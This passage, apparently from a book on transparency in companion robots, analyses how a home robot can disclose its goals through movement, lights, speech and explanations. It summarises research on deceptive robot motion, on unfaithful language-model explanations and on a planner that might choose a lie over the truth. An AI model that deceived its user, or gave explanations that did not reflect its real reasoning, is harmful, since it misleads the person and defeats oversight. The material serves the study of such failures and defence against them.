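To plan such a movement, the robot needs a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that she expects it to be efficient, and therefore favours whichever goal makes the path so far look most efficient:

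P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) ÷ exp(−V_G(S))

G is a possible goal, S is where the hand started and Q is where it is now. C is the cost of the path so far, such as its length. V_G(Q) and V_G(S) are the lowest possible costs of reaching G from Q and from S. P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the movement, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. C is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. The observer therefore updates the initial probabilities based on how much closer the movement has brought the hand to each goal.

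Suppose that Frank's glasses lie 40 cm in front of NIKA's hand and 30 cm to the right, and the television remote lies 40 cm in front and 30 cm to the left. Both are 50 cm away, and Frank thinks at first that they are equally likely goals. Let the cost be the length of the path in units of 10 cm. If NIKA moves its hand 10 cm straight towards the glasses, it gets 1 unit closer to them and 0.18 units closer to the remote. The probability that it wants the glasses is then e^1 ÷ (e^1 + e^0.18), or 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 1.20), which is 69%. Other first moves give different results:

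| First 10 cm of the reach | Closer to the glasses by | Closer to the remote by | Probability of the glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the glasses | 10 cm | 1.8 cm | 69% |
| Sideways to the right | 5.3 cm | −6.6 cm | 77% |
| Straight ahead, between the two | 7.6 cm | 7.6 cm | 50% |
| Sideways to the left | −6.6 cm | 5.3 cm | 23% |

Moving to the right first makes the reach about 5 cm longer but gives Frank a clearer hint. The exact percentages depend on the unit of cost, which in effect sets how strictly Frank expects the robot to be efficient. A real planner would replace the sharp corner with a smooth path, bending it little by little to raise the probability of the true goal and giving the early part of the movement the most weight.

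Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and they did better with the legible paths, though the effect was small. Others rated how well a path matched their expectations, and they rated the straight path higher for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, all five imagined something different. One expected it to move one joint at a time. A planner that assumes Frank expects the shortest path may therefore be wrong about him.

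In a second experiment, with usable answers from 297 people, legibility rose with moderate exaggeration of the robot's path and then levelled off. In a follow-up, people who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal and more inclined to think the robot was going for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a legible path may depart from the expected one.

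Movement can sometimes also show what a robot has inferred about its user. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person steers a robot while its software infers which object she wants and helps her reach it. When the robot moved in a way that showed its guess, users put in 27% less effort, although the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). Users could hand over control earlier because they could see that the robot had understood them. By the same logic, a user could spot a wrong guess in time to correct it.

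Results outside the tabletop are encouraging but depend on the setting. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion made physical collaboration with a robot more fluent and improved people's performance, trust or comfort. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) examines hallways, where a robot can signal either its destination or the side on which it will pass. The effects depended on which it signalled and on whether the person was distracted. Frank may miss a signal in the robot's motion if he is reading his newspaper.

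The formula also covers only the goals the observer has thought of. Frank may see from NIKA's path that it is coming to his chair and not to the window. But he can't see that it is coming to offer a quiz, and no movement could show him that a puzzle company is paying for this.

### Using the same model to mislead

*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) uses the same model of the observer to hide the robot's goal. Its planner looks for a path that keeps the observer's estimated probability of the true goal low. The robot can exaggerate its movement towards a decoy, as in the last row of the table above, switch between the two objects, or stay ambiguous for as long as possible. Exaggerating towards the decoy fooled online viewers most often.

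Twelve people then played a game against a real robot arm. They had to guess which of two bottles it would grab and take that bottle first. The robot moved predictably in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards the players trusted it less and rated it a better adversary. Seven thought it had deceived them on purpose. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had scripted the movement, and three made excuses for the arm, such as "it had to stretch its arm out". One player who recognized the deception trusted the robot as much as before, because it had broken no rules. The sample is tiny, but it suggests some people will explain away a misleading movement as clumsiness.

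In another study, 51 people watched a moving dot designed to deceive them over six rounds. Exaggerated movement fooled everyone in the first round but lost much of its effect as they caught on. Mixing deceptive and honest movements worked best overall, because people kept believing what the movements suggested. A dot is much simpler than a companion robot, but the result is worrying for Frank because a robot that is usually honest with him may be best able to mislead him occasionally.

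Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot able to plan deceptive motion can also use the model to detect when it is deceiving someone by accident. Engineers could run the same calculation on NIKA's ordinary movements and correct any that make the wrong goal seem most likely.

### When efficiency hides the goal

People can struggle to tell what a robot is doing even when its planner isn't designed to deceive them. In *Examining the Effectiveness of Obfuscatory Planning Strategies through Human Observation*, Sullivan, Porfirio and colleagues (2026) wanted to protect patients' privacy, since anyone who sees a robot take a certain drug to a certain room can infer what is wrong with the patient there. They showed 160 people animated videos of a robot making three deliveries in a hospital. Each person saw five kinds of plan and tried to name the giver, recipient and item for every delivery.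 The videos did not show the items.

| How the robot planned its deliveries | Viewers who identified none of the three | Viewers who felt confident |
|---|---|---|
| Added pointless stops | 75% | 41% |
| Alternated between deliveries | 74% | 49% |
| Advanced several deliveries at once where possible | 69% | 58% |
| Took the most efficient course | 68% | 53% |
| Finished each delivery before starting the next | 44% | 63% |

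The first three plans were designed to conceal the robot's goals, but they did not do so significantly better than the efficient plan. Only the one-at-a-time plan was significantly easier to read. Sullivan and colleagues call their results preliminary, and a larger study might find a small difference. The two columns also imply that at least a fifth of the people who watched the efficient plan felt confident even though they had identified nothing.

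Designers therefore can't assume that a robot discloses its goals just by pursuing them in plain view. If NIKA switches between tidying the table, fetching the post and checking the medicine cabinet in whatever order is quickest, Frank may not be able to tell what it is trying to do. NIKA could finish one errand before starting the next, which takes longer, or tell him what it is doing. When visitors are present, though, he may prefer the quicker order that is harder to follow.

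### Lights, ears and eyelids

In the original set-up scene, Frank could tell that NIKA was on only because it started talking. Fronemann and colleagues add three simple signals in their revision. A status light comes on when Frank switches the robot on, so he sees the effect of his action. Movable eyelids cover the cameras in its eyes when the cameras are not recording. The robot's ears light up while it is listening.

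These signals can use existing technology. The robot MiRo already has eyelids, mainly to make it look like an animal, and Pepper can light up its ears and eyes, though its designers have not used this to show when it is recording. Once NIKA has explained a signal, Frank can check it at a glance without stopping the conversation. The signals also help him notice failures. If he has told NIKA to pause all recording and its ears are still lit, he knows the command did not get through.

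A light can convey very little, however. Frank can tell from the robot's open eyelids that the camera may be recording him, but not whether the company keeps the pictures, who looks at them, or whether the software is estimating his mood from his face. He can't learn about the mood log from any of the robot's signals.

A signal's reliability also depends on how engineers connect it to the sensor. If ordinary software controls the light in NIKA's ear, a bug or a deliberately deceptive update could leave the microphone on and the light off. This is less likely if the light draws its power from the microphone's circuit. An eyelid that physically blocks the lens is better still, provided the robot has no other camera. If NIKA closed its eyes while a lens in its chest kept filming, the closed eyelids would deceive Frank in the same way as the averted gaze in Danaher's example.

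Signals that seem obvious to a designer can also be ambiguous. As Walker notes, a robot that has finished looks just like one that is waiting for something, unless a light stays on while its program is running. Frank also has to remember what each light means and be able to see it from his chair. The beep NIKA makes as it approaches is useful because he can hear it when his back is turned, but background noise can drown out a sound, and several sounds at once soon become unintelligible.

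### A live view of the robot's decisions

A screen can show much more than a light can. In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tested a live diagram of a robot's decisions on people who knew nothing about the robot. The robot, a small tracked machine, searched a pen for humans. Its program had six "drives" in order of priority, including sleeping to save power, avoiding obstacles, detecting a human, and roaming. The diagram showed the drives and highlighted whichever parts of the program were active.

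In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and about half of them saw the diagram beside it. In the second, 55 adults at a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot, and the researchers switched the diagram on for some periods and off for others. Participants then described what the robot was doing and why, and the researchers scored their answers for accuracy.

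| Measure | Video only (22 people) | Video with diagram (23) | Robot only (28) | Robot with diagram (27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of their account (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said it was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rated intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The diagram clearly improved accuracy in both experiments. A member of the research group recounts in The Conversation that, without it, several people were sure the robot was trying to throw something into a bucket, and others wondered if it was going to complete an abstract picture in the room. People made these guesses even though nobody had arranged the room to mislead them.

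Wortham and colleagues expected people who could see the program at work to be less inclined to describe the robot in mental terms. Instead, those who watched the video with the diagram were more likely to say the robot was thinking. The researchers suspect that people take moving around a room for granted and were surprised by how many steps it involved. The effect was borderline in the video experiment (p = 0.050) and not significant with the real robot, so it may not be reliable. But it gives some reason to doubt Páez's suggestion that people find it harder to see a mind in a robot once they are shown its architecture.

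Even with the diagram, people scored little more than half marks on average, though the robot had only six drives. NIKA would be much harder to draw. The labels in the Bristol diagram were accurate because engineers had built the program from the parts it showed. A learned policy has no such parts, so somebody would have to invent the labels. "Cheer Frank up" could then be attached to whatever raises the acceptance rate. A screen also draws the user's eyes away from the robot, as Pepper's transcripts did in Paris.

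The robot could describe its decisions aloud instead. *The Muttering Robot*, by Wortham and Rogers, reports initial experiments in which a robot that spoke its choice of behaviour improved people's understanding about as much as a visual display did. A robot that muttered all day would probably infuriate Frank, though. The article in The Conversation suggests letting users adjust how much of this information they receive as they get to know a robot's tasks, which seems right for a machine that lives with someone for years.

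### Explaining by correcting the user's picture

In conversation, NIKA can fit an explanation to what Frank already believes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) treats explanation as *model reconciliation*. The robot has a model of the task, and the user has her own picture of the robot's goals and abilities. If the robot's plan looks wrong to her, it can either choose a plan she would expect or correct her picture. An efficient correction mentions only the differences that matter.

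Suppose Frank asks for tea and NIKA sets off with the tray along the hall, which seems to him a silly route. His picture of the situation differs from the robot's in three ways. He thinks NIKA can carry a tray over the raised sill in the dining room, but it can't. He thinks a rug in the hall would slow it down by 15 seconds, but Rachel has removed the rug. He also thinks the battery is full, but it is at 60%.

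| Route | NIKA's model | Frank's picture | After he hears about the sill | After he also hears about the rug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining room | Impossible | 20 seconds | Impossible | Impossible |
| Hall | 40 seconds | 55 seconds | 55 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Patio | 50 seconds | 50 seconds | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Best route | Hall | Dining room | Patio | Hall |

The software searches for the smallest set of corrections that would lead Frank to see the hall as the best route too. Mentioning the rug alone isn't enough, because he would still prefer the dining room. Mentioning the sill alone would make him wonder about the patio. He needs to hear about both, but not about the battery, which makes no difference to the choice. So NIKA can say, "I can't get over the dining-room sill with a tray, and Rachel has taken up the rug in the hall."

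This method neatly avoids boring people, but it has a serious gap when the worry is concealment. It corrects only beliefs that make the robot's plan look wrong, so it leaves in place any false belief that makes the plan look right. If Frank thinks NIKA turns up after lunch out of tact, the timing already makes sense to him, so the software doesn't explain it or mention the mood log. Likewise, the sponsored puzzle looks like a reasonable choice as long as Frank assumes that NIKA chose it for his benefit.

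A designer can close the gap by broadening the purpose of the corrections. They should make the plan look right and also remove any false belief about the robot's goals or premises that could affect the user's decision. The software also has to estimate what Frank believes, and the estimate may be wrong. When it is uncertain, NIKA can ask him, "Do you know why I've come now?"

### Explanations from a language model

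Frank won't phrase his questions in a planner's vocabulary, and researchers now use language models to translate between everyday language and the planner's. In *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), a language model receives descriptions of what a robot can do and what it has done in the past five minutes, and answers the user's question as if it were the robot. In one version, a second language model adjusts the answer to what the user already knows. The experiments involve a hospital patrol robot and a kitchen assistant robot.

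In such a system, the program that explains a decision did not make it and can use only the information it receives. Five minutes of activity may be enough to explain why a robot has stopped in a corridor, but not why NIKA comes at three o'clock, which depends on weeks of refusals and a rule the software wrote earlier. Designers would have to give the language model the log, the rule and the measure used in training. If they leave out the sponsor, the model can give Frank a long, polite answer that never mentions it.

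Two recent studies show why companies will find these explanations attractive. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted the robot more (correlation 0.949). *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which does not involve robots, found that people trusted an AI system more, and felt they understood it better, when a language model added text to visual explanations of its decisions. These two increases went together. Neither result shows that people understood the systems correctly, and a fluent but false explanation might have pleased them just as much.

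### Asking for permission in steps

Dialogue also lets Frank change what the robot does. Fronemann and colleagues recommend *cascading consent*, in which NIKA switches on its sensors one after another and asks about each as it comes up, instead of relying on one set of terms and conditions. Combined with their graded options and a later request to renew his consent, this might work as follows:

| When | What NIKA asks | What happens if he refuses |
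|---|---|---|
| He has just switched it on | "May I listen, so that you can talk to me?" | He uses buttons or an app |
| It first needs to cross the room | "May I open my eyes to see where I'm going?" | It stays where he puts it and talks to him from there |
| It is about to start the mood log | "May I note when you turn down a quiz, so that I can ask at better times?" | It asks at a time he chooses |
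| Three months later | "You've been letting me use my cameras. Is that still all right?" | It closes its eyelids and returns to the limited version |

NIKA can't hear Frank's answer to the first question until he has agreed to let it listen, so he needs a button to press. Fronemann and colleagues also suggest a separate app where he can see and change all his choices. This would help if he had trouble speaking, or had guests and didn't want to discuss his privacy settings in front of them.

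Cascading consent is better than having Frank accept terms by flicking a switch, but it mainly covers sensors and data. He could agree separately to the microphone, the cameras and the log without realising that together they let the robot learn how to get him to agree to things. NIKA should therefore also ask about the purpose, for example, "May I use these notes to work out how to persuade you?" If that question seems too alarming to ask, the designers should probably reconsider the practice.

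Frequent questions can also wear people down. A robot that asked every morning to turn its cameras back on would eventually get permission, so a refusal should last at least as long as a permission does. If Frank starts saying yes just to get on with his breakfast, his later answers are weak evidence of what he wants.

### Matching the information to the channel

Researchers have seldom compared these channels directly, but *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) tests body motion, lights, text and audio against each other. Until there is more such evidence, designers have to choose a channel by what it can convey. Walker advises them to prefer channels that users already know, avoid competing for a sense that is already busy, and plan critical signals early enough to build them into the robot's hardware. Speech is natural, but it leads people to expect the robot to understand whatever they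 say back.

| What Frank needs to know | Main channel | Backup | What the main channel leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where NIKA is going or what it is reaching for | Legible movement | A few words if he looks puzzled or isn't watching | Why it is going there |
| Whether it is watching or listening | Eyelids and lit ears | A list of active sensors in the app | What happens to the recordings |
| The goal of an activity, and whose goal it is | Speech, before he decides | A permanent entry in the app | Details he may want to check later |
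| What the software has inferred about him | An app where he can correct it | Speech, when he asks in private | Whether an entry affected today's decision |
| Why it made a particular decision | Speech, fitted to what he already believes | A written record | False beliefs that he has no reason to question |
| How the whole decision process works | A live diagram, mainly for engineers and inspectors | A short spoken summary | Anything the designers did not label |
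| What he can allow or refuse | Questions in steps, with a button for the answer | Settings in the app | What all the permissions add up to |

Goals need to be put into words more than any other item in the table does. Movement can show only the immediate physical goal, and a light shows no goal unless somebody has explained what the light means. In the sponsor case, NIKA should mention the payment aloud each time it offers a sponsored puzzle, because Frank may not remember last week's explanation and won't open an app to check whether an invitation is an advertisement.

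## Checking that a disclosure is true, understood and not itself manipulative

A company can choose the right facts and a suitable channel and still mislead Frank. The explanation may be false, he may misunderstand it, or the company may be using it to steer him. It makes sense to check in that order, because testing whether Frank understands a false explanation is of little use, and it is hard to tell how an explanation affects his choices if he hasn't understood it.

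### Whether the stated reason is the real one

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning of the model behind it. An explanation can be plausible enough to convince people without being faithful. Suppose NIKA tells Frank that it came at three o'clock because he usually says no before lunch. The program that writes the explanation may simply have produced a reason that fits the log. Or NIKA may have relied a little on the log and much more on an estimate of how lonely Frank sounds. Frank can't detect either problem by checking the explanation against his memory, because he really does usually say no before lunch.

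Engineers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing its premise on a copy of the software. They could swap Frank's morning and afternoon refusals and rerun the decision with everything else unchanged. If the explanation is faithful, the copy should now invite him in the morning and say that he usually refuses after lunch.

| Time of the invitation | Explanation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
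| Changes | Changes to match | The stated reason makes a difference |
| Stays the same | Changes | The explanation follows the log, but something else sets the time |
| Changes | Stays the same | The log matters, but the explanation comes from a fixed script or an old rule |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The log doesn't matter, or another reason was enough by itself |

The last result is easy to misread. If Rachel has also told the robot to come only in the afternoon, swapping the refusals won't change the time, even though the refusals alone would have been enough to determine it. The engineers would have to remove her instruction too and repeat the swap.

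These checks also need controls, as *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) shows. Language models chose between several candidates and then named a fact missing from the profile of one they had rejected. In one case, a model rejected a film because the profile didn't mention its director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same place didn't change its answer.

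Over all 1,264 items, the results were mixed. The experiments used three designs and six open models, all small by current standards. In one design, the missing fact changed the models' choices more than the unrelated sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). In the other two, this difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The strongest result came from where the unrelated sentence was placed. In the design with six candidates, the same sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the candidate the model had named than to one the model had never mentioned. Without controls, an auditor could easily mistake this effect for proof that the stated reason mattered.

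Some of the reasons a model gives are visibly wrong even without editing the profile. In a pilot with three models, about 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing. Auditors can make similar mistakes. In 17.1% of the responses that could be checked, one of Rastogi's rules for reading the models' answers had picked the option the model had just rejected as its answer. Left uncorrected, this error would have produced six significant results instead of four.

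Engineers can also ask the model what would have changed its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts the answer as faithful if making the suggested change alters the model's decision. NIKA's engineers could ask, "What would have made you come in the morning?" and then test the answer by making that change.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a test that edits the explanation instead of the premise. The model answers a question given its own explanation, rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, then answers again in a new session given the rewritten version. If the answer changes to the intended one, the original explanation counts as faithful. This is weaker evidence for Frank's purposes, because a model that accepted any explanation it was given would also pass.

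### How faithful current models are

The most encouraging result comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which some models tried to predict how another model would behave, with and without its explanations. The explanations made the predictions more accurate for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. So the explanations contain information about how the models decide, but an average gain doesn't show that any particular explanation is true.

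Faithfulness also depends heavily on the model and the dataset, according to *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), which concluded that such explanations cannot generally be trusted. A company therefore has to test the model that explains NIKA's decisions on those decisions, rather than rely on a good result from another task. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice. A single changed answer may be due to chance, so engineers should run each version several times.

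Checking a robot's disclosure also means checking whether its movements match the text. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, and some of these models write out a plan first. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a written plan and the physical result of the robot's actions the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap".

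*DeepThinkVLA* (2025) suggests that a robot's written reasoning can have no effect on what it does. When the researchers changed how a robot's actions played out, a model that had learned to write reasoning from examples lost 32.0 percentage points of performance, while a model that wrote no reasoning lost 31.6. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps only if training ties it to success at the task.

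*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) studies car-driving models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then output a path. The paper distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model selects its action. A second AI model checked five links between the scene, the text and the path in about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. Its judgments had matched those of the majority of human annotators 87% to 95% of the time.

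| Training of the driving model | Consistent overall | Justification fits the path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Further training for accurate paths | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Further training for accurate paths and consistency | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Training for consistency helped, and the paths were only slightly less accurate than with training for accuracy alone, but nearly four in ten outputs still contained a mismatch. Consistency also doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model could write a coherent justification and compute the path in some other way. Foutter and colleagues describe a stricter test, in which someone overwrites a step in the text. If "keep lane" is replaced with "turn right", a model that acts on its own reasoning should turn right. They consider this impractical as a training method, but NIKA's engineers could try it on a sample of decisions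 by replacing "invite Frank to a quiz" with "leave him alone" and checking whether the robot does so.

The models did much worse in unusual situations. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. One model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but sped up. The model trained for consistency recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason in 7.6% of cases, compared with about 4.5% for the others. That is roughly five scenes against three, too small a difference to show much about which training is better. The low scores matter more, although they may partly reflect the fact that none of the models had seen AI-generated images in training. They are a reason to test a companion robot's explanations on unusual days, such as when Frank is ill or has guests, as well as on ordinary ones.

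### A small audit of NIKA

The numbers in this example are invented. Engineers replay 100 of NIKA's past invitations on a copy of its software. They repeat this after each of several edits and count how often the time of the invitation and the explanation change.

| Edit to the copy | Invitation changed | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| None (a plain repeat) | 4 | 5 |
| Change Frank's favourite colour | 6 | 6 |
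| Swap his morning and afternoon refusals | 31 | 88 |
| Delete the estimate of how lonely he sounds | 58 | 7 |

The first two rows show how much changes by chance or because of an irrelevant edit. Swapping the refusals changed the invitation in 25 more cases than changing the colour did, give or take about 10, so the reason NIKA gives Frank has some basis. But deleting the loneliness estimate changed the invitation in 52 more cases and hardly changed the explanation, so the robot acts mostly on Frank's estimated loneliness even though its explanation cites the log.

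A faithful explanation would be something like "I come when you sound lonely, because you usually say yes then." Few companies would want their robot to say this, which is a good reason to remove the loneliness estimate from the decision instead of rewording the explanation. The engineers would then have to repeat the audit, because the software might start using another sign of loneliness, such as how long the television has been on.

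An audit like this finds only the causes that someone thinks to test. The inventory of goals and premises is the obvious place to start. In the sponsor case, the engineers should also set the payment to zero and check whether NIKA still picks the same puzzles. They need to audit the software version running in Frank's house. Because NIKA keeps writing new rules about him, an explanation that was faithful in March may no longer be faithful in June.

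### A scale for perceived transparency

After checking that an explanation is true, the company has to find out how users understand it. Researchers have usually written their own question or two for this, such as whether a robot was predictable. In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) developed a standard questionnaire, the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS).

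They began with 64 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements covered four expected parts of transparency: whether people can tell what the robot is doing, whether it explains itself, whether they can predict it, and whether they understand how it works overall. Some were worded negatively to detect people who agree with everything.

In the first experiment, 322 people recruited online looked at pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. The eight versions varied in how legible, explained and predictable the robot's behaviour was. The researchers used exploratory factor analysis, a statistical method that groups statements people tend to answer in similar ways. They dropped statements that fitted no group well, fitted two groups about equally, or nearly duplicated others. This left 26 statements in three groups, or factors, instead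 of the expected four.

| Factor | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illegibility | 10 | "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me." |
| Explainability | 7 | "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions." |
| Predictability | 9 | "It is easy for me to foresee the robot's future actions." |

The second experiment tested whether the same three factors would appear again. In it, 901 people, about 300 for each of the English, German and Italian versions, watched a video of the robot Pepper behaving either transparently or not. Three factors fitted the answers better than one, two or four, though the fit was weaker in German. People trusted the transparent robot more. They also rated it about two standard deviations higher, so the scale easily detects large differences. Average scores aren't strictly comparable between languages, and Angelopoulos and colleagues advise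 caution in combining the three factors into a single score.

The scale would be useful to NIKA's designers for comparing two versions of an explanation, but less useful for finding out what to fix. In the first experiment, making the robot more predictable also improved its ratings for explainability and legibility, so a low score on one factor doesn't necessarily show which feature caused it. The participants' average ages were about 30 and 38, and they only looked at a robot. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend testing the scale on people who interact with one.

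### Asking what users understood

The scale measures perceived transparency, or how well people feel they understand a robot. None of its 26 statements has a right answer. If Frank agrees that "It is clear to me what the robot does" while believing that NIKA forgets every conversation, he raises NIKA's score. A smooth but false explanation could raise it further. In the Bristol experiment with the searching robot, half of the people without a diagram said they understood its objective, but the group's descriptions were mostly inaccurate.

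To find out what Frank understood, a company has to ask him questions he can get wrong or give him a task that tests his understanding.

| Question or task | What a wrong answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| "If you started saying yes at ten in the morning, what would NIKA do?" | He doesn't realise that it learns from his answers |
| "Who else gains if you do this puzzle?" | He missed the sponsor |
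| "What happens if you say no?" | He thinks that refusing has consequences, such as a report to Rachel |
| "Can you show me how to stop it keeping notes?" | He knows about the control but can't use it |

The first question is especially useful because Frank can't answer it by repeating what NIKA told him. A person should ask the questions, since Frank may want to please NIKA, and should make clear that wrong answers are the design's fault. Asking users who haven't heard the explanation the same questions also helps, because if they do just as well, the explanation didn't teach users anything. Asking Frank again after two weeks would show what he remembers when he has to decide.

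Ratings are still worth collecting alongside the answers, because comparing the two can identify users who are confident but wrong. Unlike users who know they don't understand the robot, these users have no reason to ask for help, so designers should worry most about explanations that raise people's confidence without improving their answers.

### How a true explanation can still steer people

An explanation can be true and understood and still serve mainly to influence the person who hears it. The best-known argument for this is in Wang's *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022), which uses the example of the FICO credit score. Over 90% of lenders in the United States use the score, and the kinds of data that go into it are public. Klenk's *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023) reconstructs the argument in two steps.

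Wang first argues that disclosure creates norms. When people learn that the score rewards paying bills on time, they also learn what a responsible borrower is supposed to be like. They gradually come to see this norm as natural, and the score as scientific and neutral, so they stop asking whether the score is unfair or could work differently. Wang then argues that this benefits the lenders, who get well-disciplined customers and can charge them interest at a lower risk of default. Since the lenders have far more power than the borrowers, Wang thinks the disclosure exploits the borrowers' vulnerability and is therefore manipulative.

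*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* uses an economic model to show that a firm can gain from revealing its algorithm under a broad set of conditions, while users may not always be better off. A firm's willingness to be open is therefore not proof of good intentions, though gaining from a disclosure doesn't make it manipulative.

Ulrik Franke replied that people could accept Wang's description and still disagree about whether anything is wrong. He borrowed the philosopher Robert Nozick's test of whether you would still want to do something as much if you knew what caused you to want it. Someone who learns why prompt payment raises the score may still want to pay on time, because lending depends on it. But a person who uses a credit card because a little extra debt doesn't lower the score may reconsider on learning that lenders profit from the interest. On this view, how much people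 should care depends on how often disclosure leads them to do things that fail the test. Franke also pointed out that nobody can examine the causes of everything they do.

Wang answered that manipulation is a political matter as well as a personal one. People needn't reflect on every purchase, but a democracy needs citizens who can reflect when they want to. A system can also be unjust even if the people in it are content. Wang recommends combining disclosure with attention to who holds power.

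Klenk agrees that transparency can manipulate but thinks Wang's argument doesn't show it. People everywhere follow norms and treat them as objective, often to their benefit, so this tendency isn't obviously a weakness. If the credit system is unfair, the unfairness lies in the system, and keeping the system secret would hardly help borrowers. At worst, Klenk argues, the disclosure fails to free them from an already bad situation. This last point is less convincing, because a reassuring explanation leaves people worse off if it stops them from challenging a system they would otherwise have changed. But Klenk is right that nobody has shown that this happens.

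His repair uses the indifference view, on which a manipulator doesn't care whether his method reveals reasons to the target. On this view, whether a company's transparency is manipulative depends on why the company chose that way of being transparent. A company that explains its algorithm in a video is manipulating users if it chose the video because it expected this to win their favour, but not if it chose it because videos help people learn. An auditor can therefore look for which explanations the company considered and how it chose between them.

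A robot could raise the same problem. Suppose NIKA gives Frank a daily "mind score" and explains it accurately. He gets ten points for a quiz and loses five for a refusal. He understands this perfectly, but soon feels that saying no is a small failure. If the company had tried several explanations of the score, the one it kept would be manipulative in Klenk's sense if the company chose it because it led users to accept the most quizzes, but not if the company chose it because it helped users answer questions about the score correctly. Either way, a score that punishes refusals would be a bad idea. Franke's test would be to tell Frank why he loses points for refusing and see whether he still wants to play.

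Klenk's view has the odd result that a clear, informative notice counts as manipulation if the company would have used any wording that satisfied a regulator. He softens this in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* (2024), where he says that manipulative transparency may still be permissible, for instance if it informs users well. Frank probably has little to complain about if the company gives him a good explanation for a bad reason. The company's motive matters more for predicting what it will do when an honest explanation starts to cost it money.

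The view is also hard to apply when no person chose the explanation. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) argues that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude that is often missing when algorithms influence people online. He would focus instead on the risk to users' autonomy. If NIKA's software learned by itself which explanations lead people to say yes, an auditor could examine what its training rewarded instead of looking for a motive.

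Franke's second reply, in *Algorithmic Transparency, Manipulation, and Two Concepts of Liberty* (2024), is about the proposed remedy. It draws on Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, which is freedom from outside constraints, and positive liberty, which is living as one's "higher self" would. Franke warns that anyone who sets out to protect people's higher selves may end up imposing their own idea of what those people should want. Klenk replies that the indifference view requires influencers only to try to reveal reasons, and doesn't specify what people should conclude from them. Klenk's reply seems right, but Franke's warning applies well to companion robots. A designer who selects explanations to bring out a version of Frank who would love brain training is again steering him for his own good.

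### Explanations that a planner could make up

Software that chooses its own explanations can choose false ones. Model reconciliation searches for the smallest set of corrections to the user's beliefs, but the search does not require those corrections to be true, so designers have to add that requirement.

A planner that only minimises the number of corrections can select a lie over an honest explanation. When NIKA carries the tea tray along the hall, the honest explanation needs two corrections, one about the dining-room sill and one about the rug in the hall. But NIKA could also convince Frank with one false statement, "The hall takes me only 15 seconds." Frank thinks the dining room takes 20 seconds and the patio 50, so he would immediately agree that the hall is best.

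The lie about the hall looks like a harmless white lie of the kind that Isaac defends. It spares Frank a boring explanation and gets him his tea, and many people accepted a similar lie, the one the robot told Maria about her husband.

However, Frank will use this explanation again. The hall really takes 40 seconds, and he may one day count on NIKA to bring his inhaler in 15. He may also stop trusting the robot's other explanations if he times it. Unlike Maria, he isn't distressed by the truth, so the lie's only benefit to him is a slightly shorter explanation.

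The planner should be able to choose only from statements that are true in its own model, and engineers should check a sample of them against the actual house, since the model may be wrong. The planner could still mislead Frank by choosing which true statements to tell him, so an auditor should also check what it left out and whether he would have decided differently if he had known.

### When an influence survives being announced

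The end-of-life care experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues showed that disclosure, often meant as a remedy for hidden influence, doesn't necessarily weaken that influence. Klenk cites a similar finding by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues that telling people they are seeing a personalised advertisement doesn't significantly change their decisions.

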